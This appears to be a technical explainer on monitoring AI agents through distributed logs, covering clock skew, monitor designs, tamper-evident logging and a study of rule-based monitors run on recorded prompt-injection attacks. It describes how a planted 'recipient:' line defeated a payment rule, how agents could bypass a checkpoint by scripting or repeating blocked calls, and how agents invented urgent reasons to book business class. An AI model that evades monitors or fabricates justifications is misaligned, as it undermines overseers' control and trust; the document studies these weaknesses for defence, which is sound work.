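A message between the agents can establish the order of their actions even when the timestamps cannot. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two processes that must not use a shared resource at the same time. One stops using it at 50 ms by its own clock, and the other starts at 55 ms by its own. If the clocks can differ by more than 5 ms, the two uses may overlap. But if the first process sends a message after it stops, and the second starts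 only after receiving it, the uses cannot overlap, however far apart the clocks are.

Skew also makes the end of any period the monitor clears uncertain. The evidence frontier uses the times at which the agents' harnesses sent their heartbeats, and each harness reads its own clock. An event timestamped just after the frontier may have happened earlier, by as much as the skew limit, ε. The live monitor in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives verdicts only up to ε before the end of the data it holds. With a skew limit of 50 ms, a frontier of 10:20:00.000 supports a verdict up to 10:19:59.950.

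### Deadlines measured with two clocks

Rules with deadlines need more accurate clocks than rules about order. In Bonakdarpour and colleagues' model, each timestamp can differ from a common reference clock by almost ε, so an interval between timestamps from two machines can be wrong by almost 2ε.

Suppose the Tester must run a health check within 60 seconds after each deployment, and ε is 50 ms. If the timestamps are at most 59.9 seconds apart, the check was in time. If they are more than 60.1 seconds apart, it was late. Between these values, the verdict is "unknown" unless the monitor has other evidence. This range is small for a 60-second deadline, but if the deadline were 80 ms, timestamps alone could never show that a check stamped after the deployment was in time.

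*Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (Ganguly, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for two people who swap assets held on different blockchains. One of them has to claim an asset within eight time units and before the other claims theirs. With clock skew of up to two units, the same records fit both a swap that obeys this rule and one that breaks it. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that designers should not choose a deadline comparable to the clock skew.

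### Checking every order the limit allows

A definite verdict has to hold under every order and timing of events that the records and the skew limit allow, and there are often too many of these to check one by one.

Many exact monitors use an *SMT solver* instead. This is a program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The method of Tekken Valapil and colleagues can be applied to change 94. Let *r* and *d* be the readings of the Reviewer's and Deployer's clocks at the same moment, in milliseconds after 10:20:00. The solver looks for a moment at which the change is in production but not yet approved:

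- |*r* − *d*| ≤ ε, because of the skew limit;
- *r* < 0, because the approval has not happened yet;
- *d* ≥ 40, because the deployment has.

If ε is 50, the values *r* = −5 and *d* = 40 satisfy all three constraints, so the rule may have been broken. If ε is 10, there is no solution, because *r* and *d* would have to be more than 40 apart.

Each message adds a constraint. If the Reviewer sent its approval at 5 ms and the Deployer received it at 30 ms, then *r* must be more than 5 whenever *d* is at least 30. With this constraint, the solver finds no solution for any ε.

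A solution shows only that a violation was possible. To decide between "violation" and "unknown", the monitor must also check whether any allowed timing obeys the rule. With a limit of 50 ms, some allowed timing for change 94 does, so the verdict is "unknown".

### What exact checking costs

A tight limit on clock skew reduces the number of combined states that the monitor has to consider. Without clocks, ten agents with 100 events each could produce about 10²⁰ states. Tekken Valapil and colleagues cite a result that if events are further apart than the skew, the number of states grows only in proportion to the total number of events. In this example, that is on the order of a thousand states.

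Events that are closer together can still make the problem very hard. Tekken Valapil and colleagues show that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no monitor can check arbitrary conditions in polynomial time with perfect accuracy and without slowing the system down. The proof uses a worst case in which every process changes its state within one interval of length ε. Many practical conditions are easier to check, such as whether something was true of every agent at once.

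In tests on simulated runs of ten processes, usually with a skew limit of 10 ms, the solver Z3 took longer when processes exchanged more messages or changed state more often. Raising the message delay from 0.1 to 100 ms added at most half a second to the time needed to check one second of activity. As the skew limit grew, the time needed to check some conditions first rose and then fell, perhaps because longer intervals contain more events but there are fewer intervals to examine.

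If the solver needs three seconds to check each second of activity, a single machine falls further and further behind. Three machines taking turns can keep up, but each verdict arrives about three seconds late.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues found much longer running times when they checked whether drones in a small swarm stayed apart. The exact monitor took between 2.65 and 322 seconds to check one second of flight data. With four drones and skew limits of 0.2 and 0.25 seconds, it did not finish within six minutes.

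### Faster monitors that abstain more often

Bonakdarpour and colleagues therefore designed an approximate monitor that avoids the solver. It works in three steps:

1. Around each recorded change with timestamp *t*, mark the interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε in which the change could have happened. Cut the timeline wherever one of these intervals begins or ends.
2. For each agent and each segment of the timeline, list the sequences of values that could have occurred there.
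3. Combine these lists according to the rule. Report a definite verdict only if every combination gives the same one.

The monitor saves time by not checking whether its choices for different segments are consistent. For example, if a revocation's time range covers two segments, the monitor may include a run in which the revocation happens in both, even though the Reviewer revoked the approval only once.

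Such impossible runs cannot make a definite verdict wrong, because the monitor also checks every run that was possible. If all the runs break the rule, then so does the run that actually happened. But one impossible run that obeys the rule is enough to turn a correct "violation" into "unknown".

On randomly generated traces, the approximate monitor was between 2,320 and 397,000 times faster than the exact one in every configuration where the exact one always finished. The approximate monitor took less than 1.4 ms on average. Part of its advantage comes from the software, because it is compiled C++ while the exact monitor is in Python, and the researchers' changes to the exact method made it slower than the original version.

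The loss of precision depended on the rule:

| Type of rule | Definite verdicts that became "unknown" |
|---|---|
| Four rules without time limits | 0 to 43 percent, depending on the rule and settings |
| The same rules, without the easy cases | 47 to 54 percent |
| Response within 1 time unit | 7 percent of satisfactions, 69 percent of violations |
| Response within 2 time units | 12 percent of satisfactions, 75 percent of violations |

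The easy cases are traces in which the values at the start or end alone determine the verdict. They are common in random data, so the first row probably makes the method look more precise than it would be on difficult logs.

The method leaves most missed deadlines undecided, although it never reports that they were met. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to catch violations. The method can combine possible times for a response that could not all occur in one run, so it often treats a timely response as possible when none was.

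A team can recover the lost verdicts by running the exact monitor whenever the approximate one returns "unknown". Bonakdarpour and colleagues estimate that this combination is only 1.27 times as fast as exact monitoring alone. The approximate monitor was undecided on 33 percent of the traces, but those traces accounted for 79 percent of the exact monitor's running time. If a release script can hold a deployment when the verdict is "unknown", the approximate monitor may be enough by itself.

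The approximate method can also run live for rules about the past, such as the deployment rule. It then keeps at most the last 2ε of input, and earlier results going back as far as the rule's longest time limit. In tests, it processed each new portion of the log in under 2 ms on average, and this time stayed nearly constant as the log grew.

### When the assumed limit is wrong

All of these methods depend on a correct value for ε. Suppose the monitor is set to ε = 10 ms, but the Deployer's clock is 45 ms ahead. The monitor then clears change 94, even though the deployment happened before the approval.

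In *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2016), Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how often a wrong limit leads to errors. They note that network delays, faults or disturbances in clock synchronisation can temporarily change the real limit.

They studied monitors that look for a state in which a condition holds for every process at once, such as every agent having write access to production. Their monitor reports such a state if it *could* have occurred under the assumed limit. They compare its reports with the states that were possible under the real limit, not with the true trace:

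- *Precision* is the share of reported states that were possible under the real limit.
- *Recall* is the share of states possible under the real limit that the monitor reported.

In their model, each of *n* processes meets its condition at random, with probability β in each unit of time, and the condition then holds for ℓ units. The probability that a state allowed by the order of messages also fits a skew limit of *x* is

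f(*x*) = (1 − (1 − β)^(*x* + ℓ − 1))^(*n* − 1).

If *m* is the smaller of the assumed and real limits, then

precision = f(*m*) / f(assumed limit), and recall = f(*m*) / f(real limit).

If the assumed limit is too low, precision stays at 100 percent but recall falls. If it is too high, recall stays at 100 percent but precision falls. For five processes, with β at 1 percent per millisecond and conditions that hold for one millisecond, the formulas give:

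| Real limit | Assumed limit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100 ms | 100% | 29% |
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 60% | 100% |
| 1,000 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 97% |
| 1,000 ms | 2,000 ms | almost 100% | 100% |

The same relative error therefore matters much more when the real limit is small. When the real limit is 1,000 ms, nearly every state that the message order allows was possible, so the assumed limit makes little difference.

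Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues also considered a monitor that assumes no limit and relies only on messages. With β at 1 percent and a real limit of 200 time units, 43.71 percent of its reports were false with five processes and 93.51 percent with 20. Raising β to 5 percent cut the false share with 20 processes to 0.08 percent, because states that met the condition within the real limit were much more common.

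The change from mostly false to mostly correct reports can be abrupt. For 50 processes that each meet their condition about once a second, the precision of a monitor without a limit rises from 27 to 83 percent, according to the formula, as the real limit increases from about 3.6 to 5.6 seconds. Simulations agreed well with the model, but real agents are less random than the simulated processes. When the researchers made the processes influence one another, they had to adjust *n* and β to keep the predictions close.

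One suggestion is to favour recall for rare, serious conditions, where a team can tolerate investigating some false reports. Precision matters more for frequent conditions, since the monitor will have other chances to catch them.

A monitor that answers "unknown" in doubtful cases makes different errors from the one in the study:

| Assumed limit | Monitor that reports every possible violation | Monitor that reports only certain verdicts |
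|---|---|---|
| Too low | Missed violations | False violations and false all-clears |
| Too high | False violations | More "unknown" verdicts |

If a monitor must be sound, overestimating the limit on clock skew is safer than underestimating it. A limit that is too high makes the monitor less useful, but one that is too low can make its definite verdicts false.

### When the monitor has only arrival times

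Some records have no usable timestamp from the agent's machine, so the monitor has to infer when events occurred from when their records arrived. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay between an event and its record's arrival into *latency*, which is the same for every record, and *jitter*, an additional delay that varies between records. If the latency is *L* and the jitter is at most *J*, each record takes between *L* and *L* + *J* to arrive.

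In their example, event *a* must occur within 10 ms after the system starts, and event *b* must not occur in the first 20 ms. The monitor receives the record of *a* at 17.3 ms and the record of *b* at 27.1 ms. For the system to have obeyed the rule,

- *a* must have occurred by 10 ms, so its record took at least 17.3 − 10 = 7.3 ms;
- *b* must have occurred after 20 ms, so its record took less than 27.1 − 20 = 7.1 ms.

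No constant delay can be both at least 7.3 ms and less than 7.1 ms. The monitor can therefore report a violation even without knowing the latency.

In any run that obeys the rule, *b* occurs more than 10 ms after *a*, but the records arrived only 9.8 ms apart. Constant latency does not change the interval between them, so only jitter of more than 0.2 ms could make a run that obeys the rule produce these records. The violation is therefore certain if jitter is at most 0.2 ms.

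With jitter of up to 0.3 ms, the certainty disappears. If the latency is 7 ms, for example, the same two arrivals could have come from either of these runs:

| Jitter of *a* | Jitter of *b* | *a* occurred at | *b* occurred at | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 0 ms | 10.0 ms | 20.1 ms | Obeyed |
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 10.3 ms | 20.1 ms | Broken |

The verdict is now "unknown", but the method of Fränzle and colleagues also calculates which latencies could make the rule true. Here the latency would have to be at least 7 ms and less than 7.1 ms. If a separate measurement shows that the latency is 5 ms, the monitor can report a violation.

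More records do not always help. Suppose *a* must occur within 10 ms, its record arrives at 15 ms, and the latency is constant but known only to be between 0 and 10 ms. The event was in time if the latency is at least 5 ms and late otherwise. Fränzle and colleagues prove that no later observation can settle this case, so the team would need better information about the channel.

The same reasoning applies to rules with longer deadlines. Suppose an agent must run a health check within 60 seconds of deploying a change, and the records of the two events arrive 59.5 seconds apart. If jitter is at most 0.2 seconds, the check was in time. If jitter can reach one second, the true interval could be anything from 58.5 to 60.5 seconds, so the verdict is "unknown".

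Batching is a common source of jitter. A processor that sends its records every five seconds may hold one record for almost the full interval and send the next almost immediately. Even if network delay is constant, a monitor then cannot determine from arrival times whether the agent met a deadline when the margin is only a second or two.

Fränzle and colleagues assume that all records travel through one channel, that none are lost, and that jitter does not change their order. If approvals and deployments come from separate audit logs, each log has its own latency. The latencies no longer cancel out, so the monitor needs a bound on their difference. A timestamp from the harness is therefore usually more useful than an arrival time, if the harness's clock is reliable.

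### Agents that act within seconds or milliseconds

Protocols such as the Network Time Protocol (NTP) keep clocks close together by exchanging messages over a network. Danielsson and Sánchez consider an almost shared clock realistic in settings such as smart buildings, where a monitor works in cycles of seconds or tens of seconds and the skew is at most a few milliseconds.

Many AI agents work at a similar pace, because a language model often spends seconds generating each action. But a harness can also run a script that makes many tool calls within milliseconds. Suppose a revocation and a deployment on different machines are equally likely to be any distance apart, up to some maximum in either direction. The probability that their timestamps cannot establish the order is then roughly:

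| Maximum distance between the events | ε = 10 ms | ε = 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 ms | 10% | 50% |

Ordinary timestamps are therefore enough to decide almost every case at either limit when agents act seconds apart, but many cases remain undecided when agents act within milliseconds of each other.

A team that takes ε from a synchronisation service's stated accuracy has to check what the figure means. An average error cannot serve as ε, because the clocks will sometimes be further apart. A maximum error relative to a reference clock has to be doubled. If every clock is within 5 ms of the reference, one may be 5 ms ahead and another 5 ms behind, so ε is 10 ms.

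Systems can also delay actions slightly so that their timestamps establish the order of events. Tekken Valapil and colleagues describe how Google's Spanner database uses closely synchronised clocks and keeps transactions from overlapping within the period of uncertainty. The Deployer's harness could likewise wait until its clock is more than ε past the approval's timestamp before it deploys. With a limit of 50 ms, the wait would hardly be noticeable, and the timestamps would prove that the approval came first.

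Waiting does not help the team determine whether a revocation came before or after the deployment if the two happened within 50 ms of each other. To establish the order, the team needs a message between the agents or a single component that handles both actions and records them in sequence.

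## Checking before the action or reading the log afterwards

A component that handles both approvals and deployments can record their order, and if requests reach it before the actions take place, it can also make the agent wait for a verdict. Monitoring is *synchronous* if the system pauses at an event until the monitor responds, and *asynchronous* if the system keeps running while the monitor processes a buffer of events. A monitor that reads delayed logs is asynchronous, so it reports an unapproved deployment only after the change is live.

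### Who waits, and when

There are several arrangements between these extremes. Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*, compare five of them, using the rule that a user cannot make a transaction before logging in:

| Arrangement | Who waits for the monitor | When the monitor detects a transaction without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Completely synchronous | Every component, at every event | Before any component continues |
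| Synchronous instrumentation | The component that produced the event | Before that component continues |
| Checkpoints | Components the user selects, at points the user selects | At the next checkpoint |
| Synchronous detection | A component that makes a transaction, but not one that logs in | Before that component continues |
| Completely asynchronous | Nobody | Possibly after the component has taken further steps |

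Offline monitoring is separate from asynchronous monitoring because an offline monitor reads a stored trace, usually after the system has stopped, while an asynchronous monitor reads a trace that is still growing.

Even a synchronous monitor cannot prevent a violation if the component reports an action only after performing it. In the survey's illustration of synchronous detection, the offending component stops after it has made the transaction. To prevent an unapproved deployment, the harness has to report the Deployer's request to deploy and wait for the monitor before calling the deployment service.

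Cassar and Francalanza (2015), in *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems*, built such a protocol for Erlang, a programming language whose processes communicate only by asynchronous messages. It works as follows:

1. Before a process sends a message or calls a function that the rule mentions, added code creates a unique number, sends it to the monitor with the details of the event, and pauses the process.
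2. The monitor checks the event against the rule.
3. If there is no violation, the monitor returns an acknowledgement with the same number, and the process continues. The number is necessary because acknowledgements can arrive out of order.
4. If there is a violation, the monitor withholds the acknowledgement and the process stays blocked.

In their hybrid version, only the last event before a possible violation has to wait. Other events go to the monitor with an empty number, which means they need no acknowledgement. Under the deployment rule, a deployment request would wait, but approvals and revocations would not.

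Cassar and Francalanza measured the cost on Yaws, a web server written in Erlang. Synchronous monitoring added the most to response times, with an overhead on average 30 percent higher than that of asynchronous monitoring. The hybrid's overhead was about 15 percent higher. Cassar (2015), in *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems*, gives the additional response time, compared with asynchronous monitoring, under a load of 2,000 client requests:

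| Version of the monitors | Synchronous | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 46 ms | 9 ms |
| Partly optimised | 19 ms | 4 ms |
| Fully optimised | 9 ms | 1.5 ms |

Nian and colleagues measured a delay of the same order of magnitude, 8.3 milliseconds, for checks before tool calls. Such delays matter for a web server, but much less for an agent that spends seconds generating each action. For most AI agents, the main drawback of waiting is therefore the risk that the monitor fails. A monitor that crashes or gets stuck in a loop sends no acknowledgements, so every agent waiting for one stops. If the team prevents this by letting the Deployer proceed after a timeout, the missing answer again counts as a finding of "no violation".

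### What the wait guarantees

If the Deployer cannot act without an acknowledgement, the monitor always reaches its verdict before the deployment. It also has a record of every deployment it allowed. When the network loses a request, the Deployer gets no acknowledgement and stays blocked, so the loss delays the deployment instead of leaving a gap in the log.

Neither guarantee covers the other agents. Suppose the Reviewer has approved change 95 and revokes the approval at 10:20:00, but the record of the revocation spends five seconds in a buffer. The Deployer asks to deploy at 10:20:02. The monitor has received only the approval, so it gives its verdict on time but wrongly allows the deployment. The hybrid allows this error because approvals and revocations are among the events that do not wait for the monitor. Cassar and Francalanza leave distributed systems, where a monitor has to combine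 several partially ordered traces, to future work.

The monitor could hold the request until its evidence frontier for the Reviewer reaches 10:20:02. With a heartbeat every five seconds and a maximum delay of two seconds, that happens by 10:20:09. The monitor would then have the revocation and block the deployment. But if there had been no revocation by 10:20:02, it would release the deployment at 10:20:09, when a revocation made at 10:20:08 could still be in transit. Holding the request longer doesn't help, because the evidence always lags behind the release. If only the Deployer waits, the monitor can establish that the approval stood when the Deployer made the request, but not that it stood when the change went live.

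The team can close this gap by sending approvals and revocations through the same checkpoint and letting each take effect only when the checkpoint accepts it. The checkpoint then has all the relevant events in a single order. The team must still decide how to handle a revocation that arrives during a deployment. The checkpoint can delay the revocation until the deployment finishes, or the rule can count a deployment as occurring at the moment the checkpoint allows it.

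A separate checkpoint for each agent would not be enough. In the robot swarm, checks on individual vehicles flagged none of the nine incidents. The guards in Bollig's Causal Past Logic have a related limit, because they use only information that has reached the agent making the decision.

Like a gateway, the checkpoint has no information about actions that bypass it. If the Deployer gets permission to run a script that deploys ten changes, the checkpoint records one approved tool call and no deployments.

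### Where recent agent monitors sit

Recent monitors for AI agents differ in when they observe the agent. *MENTOR*, by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), intercepts tool calls before they run. *AgentLTL*, by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), scores finished traces but can also check calls before they run. *AgentGuard*, by Koohestani (2025), builds a model of an agent's behaviour from its live input and output.

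| Monitor | What it observes | Rule language | What it assumes about the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | The task, proposed tool calls and the tools' responses | Linear temporal logic (LTL) for order, solver constraints for arguments | The history contains every call and response in order |
| AgentLTL | Each call's tool, arguments, result and position | LTL extended to refer to data such as file names | No call is missing and the positions are correct |
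| AgentGuard | Calls to the language model, tool calls and their results | Probabilistic temporal logic | The harness reports every change of state |

The assumptions in the last column are reasonable for a single agent whose harness feeds the monitor directly, but much less so if the monitor reads merged logs from several agents.

MENTOR's example is a company manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it must not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km. It may book business class only if it has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. An LTL rule forbids bookings on a route until the agent has checked the distance for that route. A constraint solver then checks arguments such as the class of travel.

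MENTOR blocks a call if making it would leave the agent with no way to guarantee completing the task in line with the manual, whatever the tools return. It also suggests a permitted next step, because an agent that receives only refusals may keep proposing blocked calls. If the agent tries to finish before it has made the requested booking, MENTOR blocks that too.

AgentLTL scores each trace from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfies. When it runs live, it adds the proposed call to the trace so far and checks every rule it can already decide. It postpones a rule such as "every opened file must eventually be closed" until the run ends. Its rules do not cover timing or coordination between agents.

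Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on twelve kinds of workflow with artificial arithmetic tools. In one setting, AgentLTL blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. The average score rose for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule and produced the lowest scores for four of the models because they could not recover. The first setting therefore tests how well agents respond to warnings, but an agent can still break a rule by repeating the call.

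AgentGuard works asynchronously. The harness puts each change of state into a queue, and a background process uses the queue to update a *Markov decision process*. This model gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A model checker then calculates figures such as the highest probability that the agent will complete its task. In Koohestani's example, an agent that repairs software forms a hypothesis about a bug, then searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls 25 percent of the time.

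Lost records would distort these estimates without warning. If the queue lost a third of the code searches and nothing else, AgentGuard would estimate their share at 67 percent instead of 75. Developers also have to define the states by hand, so the model would miss a dangerous situation that matches none of them. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not report how often its warnings are right.

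### When the two kinds of check agree

A team might use the same rule to block actions in advance and to audit the log afterwards. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which does this with two-part rules. The *assumption* states what the agent's environment must provide, and the *guarantee* states what the agent must then do. For example, if a policy service supplies valid refund limits, the agent must keep its refunds within them.

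Xiao and colleagues prove that the live check and the later audit agree on whether the agent broke its guarantee under three conditions:

- the trace is complete;
- the environment met the assumption;
- every possible violation of the guarantee becomes certain after finitely many events, as with "never deploy without approval".

A delayed log breaks the first condition. Suppose the checkpoint receives the approval of change 96 and allows its deployment, but the log later loses the approval record. An audit of the log then reports a violation, although the checkpoint was right to allow the deployment. ContrAgent has an undecided value for duties that the agent may still fulfil, but not for records that may be missing. If both checks use the same rule and the last two conditions hold, the team can still infer from the disagreement that one check had an incomplete or incorrect trace.

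### A temporal-logic monitor on recorded attacks

The most detailed evidence about reading agent logs afterwards comes from a study of recorded attacks. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran MONPOLY, the tool that Basin and colleagues used for comparison, on agent runs that other researchers had already recorded. No agent ran during the study. The recordings came from three benchmarks:

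- *AgentDojo* contains attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, as well as ordinary tasks without attacks.
- *STAC* contains chains of tool calls that each look harmless until the last one does damage.
- *R-Judge* contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

The monitor used metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to both data values and time limits. Five general rules required approval before an agent took a destructive action, disabled protections, made a payment, sent data out, or changed devices or settings. A program translated each tool call into these categories, and MONPOLY or an equivalent checker then looked for risky actions without approval.

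| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Only 123 AgentDojo runs had no attack, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 38 percent. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically. The detection rate on R-Judge is low because many of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice, which rules about the order of actions cannot detect.

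In AgentDojo, a rule flagged a call before the final harmful one in 52.4 percent of successful attacks, and flagged only the harmful call itself in another 17.7 percent. A checkpoint that stopped the agent at the first alarm could therefore have prevented up to 70.1 percent of these attacks, assuming the agent did not find another way to do the harm. With a delayed log, some of these alarms could come too late to prevent it.

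When a warning came early, the median lead was one tool call. If records reached the monitor more than one call late, at least half of the early warnings and all the alarms about the harmful call itself would arrive after the harm. The share of attacks the monitor could prevent would fall to at most about 26 percent.

### What the benchmark logs could not decide

The detection figures provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the logs contain hardly any approvals. AgentDojo has none in 6,899 runs, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In its banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of legitimate runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts.

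These approvals are missing because AgentDojo gives the user no opportunity to approve a proposed action. The user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works alone. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask the user before they change anything. In 52.5 percent of its 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before such a change. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would detect.

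A more specific rule gave better results because it used information that was in the logs. It flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent on GPT-4o's banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2 to 70 percent. Across all the models in AgentDojo, it removed 75 false alarms from 700 legitimate banking runs and added no new ones.

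None of the three benchmarks has real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. In one log, MONPOLY accepted an agent's data export 12 hours after the user's consent and reported a violation at 48 hours, because consent expired after 24. This test confirms that MONPOLY can check such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break it.

For future benchmarks, they propose twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, and the system's state before and after. The list does not include a record number. If the state after one event did not match the state before the next, the monitor could infer that something was missing, but it could not detect the loss of an event that left the state unchanged.

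The study did not delay or remove any records from the benchmark runs. It did reorder and duplicate events in some artificial traces, and MONPOLY gave the expected verdict in all 780 tests in this group. But those tests treated the altered trace as what had really happened, whereas a faulty log changes only the received trace. Elkoussy and Perez compared responses to violations and did not test late or missing records either. The detection rates and scores from both studies therefore apply to intact logs, and a team that reads delayed logs should expect worse results.

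### Translating records into the terms of the rule

Even a complete log that arrives on time contains tool names, arguments and text, while the rule refers to approvals and deployments. Something has to translate the log entries into those terms, and a mistake in the translation produces a wrong verdict no matter how long the agent waits.

Kekatos and colleagues' program translated tool names by searching them for keywords. One keyword for approvals was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "slack" in the names of two tools that add or remove users on the messaging service Slack. The program therefore treated 595 such calls as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Fixing this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. The keyword "transaction" created the opposite risk, of false alarms, because it made the program treat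 looking up past transactions as a payment.

After these corrections, the program put 47 of 54 tools in the same category as a person had. Kekatos and colleagues then repeated the analysis with alternative translations, keeping the logs and rules the same. Detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69 to 79.9 percent, and false alarms from 26 to 43.9 percent.

Three other monitoring engines gave the same verdicts as MONPOLY on all 483 STAC chains. One was a version of MONPOLY with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm. But all of them used the same translated log, so their agreement is not evidence that the translation was right.

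Approvals are especially hard to identify. A search of STAC's tool names finds approvals in 6 of the 483 chains. A strict search of the users' messages finds them in 39, and a looser one in 70. In one chain, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The program counts the first call as an approval, although the name alone does not show that a person confirmed anything.

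The arguments of a call cause similar problems. Suppose the Reviewer approves change 97 and the Deployer then asks to deploy "latest". If somebody adds change 98 before the call runs, the Deployer puts an unapproved change into production. A monitor that resolved "latest" to 97 when it received the request would clear the deployment. The harness can prevent this by replacing "latest" with a specific change number before the check and deploying that change.

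Keywords are often not enough for free text, so MENTOR uses a language model to label the task and some tool outputs in the terms of its rules. The evaluator then applies the rules deterministically, but its result depends on these labels. Anand and colleagues found that agents often try to book business class by inventing an urgent reason. If the model labels such a reason as real and no economy seat is available, the evaluator will correctly apply the rule and allow the booking.

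Small error rates accumulate over a long run. If a model labels each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Many wrong labels would not affect the verdict, but a single false approval can clear an unapproved deployment.

MENTOR also relies on language models to translate the manual into rules. One model writes the rules, and a second writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the rules' verdicts with these labels, and a third model settles disagreements that the first two cannot resolve. Anand and colleagues note that agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual. If the models misread a sentence of the manual in the same way, the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

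Different methods of translating a rule can also give it different meanings. One of AgentLTL's rules requires that every name, file path and number in an agent's answer appear in some tool output. Elkoussy and Perez compared it with a language model that judged whether the evidence supported the answer. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers, and the judge accepted 6.4 percent. Their verdicts matched on 77.6 percent of traces, mostly because both rejected most answers, and there was almost no agreement after correcting for chance. Part of the problem is that a refusal to answer satisfies the rule automatically, since it contains nothing to check.

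A team can avoid some translation by having the Reviewer approve changes through a form that records the decision and the change number in separate fields. Where free text is unavoidable, the translator can return "unknown" for an ambiguous message, and a three-valued monitor can carry that value through to its verdict. This doesn't help when the translator misreads a message and returns a definite but wrong value.

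Attackers can exploit translation errors. The rule about payment recipients treats a recipient as familiar if earlier text contains a field name, such as "recipient:", followed by the account number. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line with the attacker's account number to each of the 403 banking runs the rule had flagged. The alarm disappeared in 94 percent of them. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the program did not interpret it as account data.

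They then changed the rule to accept a recipient only if the account number came from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked any more. On ordinary logs, the two versions flagged the same number of attacks and legitimate runs, so testing on those logs alone would not have exposed the old rule's weakness. The new version still fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or control the tool that answers it.

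## Who writes the log, and what signatures cannot show

The methods described so far assume that the records the harness writes are accurate. But the team under audit usually runs the harness, and the team could edit an unfavorable record afterwards or never write it. Cryptography can reveal that a record was edited, but not that one was never written.

### How a log can expose later edits

Tamper-evident logs rely on a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint called a hash. If the data changes, so does the hash, and nobody can in practice find other data with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, every record contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose a log has three records:

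1. The Reviewer approves change 99.
2. The Reviewer revokes the approval. This record contains the hash of record 1.
3. The Deployer deploys change 99. This record contains the hash of record 2.

If someone later alters or deletes record 2 to hide the revocation, the hash in record 3 no longer matches. The chain does not protect record 3 itself, because no later record contains its hash. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also defeat the chain by deleting record 2 and putting the hash of record 1 into the deployment record, which leaves a valid chain of two records.

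If the team holds the signing key, a digital signature does not stop it from rewriting the log, since it can sign the new version too. An outside *checkpoint* lets others detect the change. As soon as the harness has written record 3, it sends that record's hash to another party, such as an auditor. The hash depends on all three records, because each one contains the hash of the one before. If the team then rewrites any of them, the log's hash no longer matches the auditor's copy.

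| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits record 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Somebody edits record 3 | Not detected | Detected |
| Somebody deletes record 2 and rebuilds the chain | Not detected | Detected |
| The harness never writes record 2 | Not detected | Not detected |

To check a chain, the auditor needs every record in it. A *Merkle tree* makes it possible to check one record without the others. The harness hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With three records, it can use the third one twice:

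root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₃)),

where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of record *i*. If the auditor holds the root as a checkpoint, the team can prove that the revocation was in the log by supplying record 2, h₁ and H(h₃, h₃). The auditor computes h₂ from the record, combines the hashes and compares the result with the root. Such proofs stay short even for long logs. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, reports a proof of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 records, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

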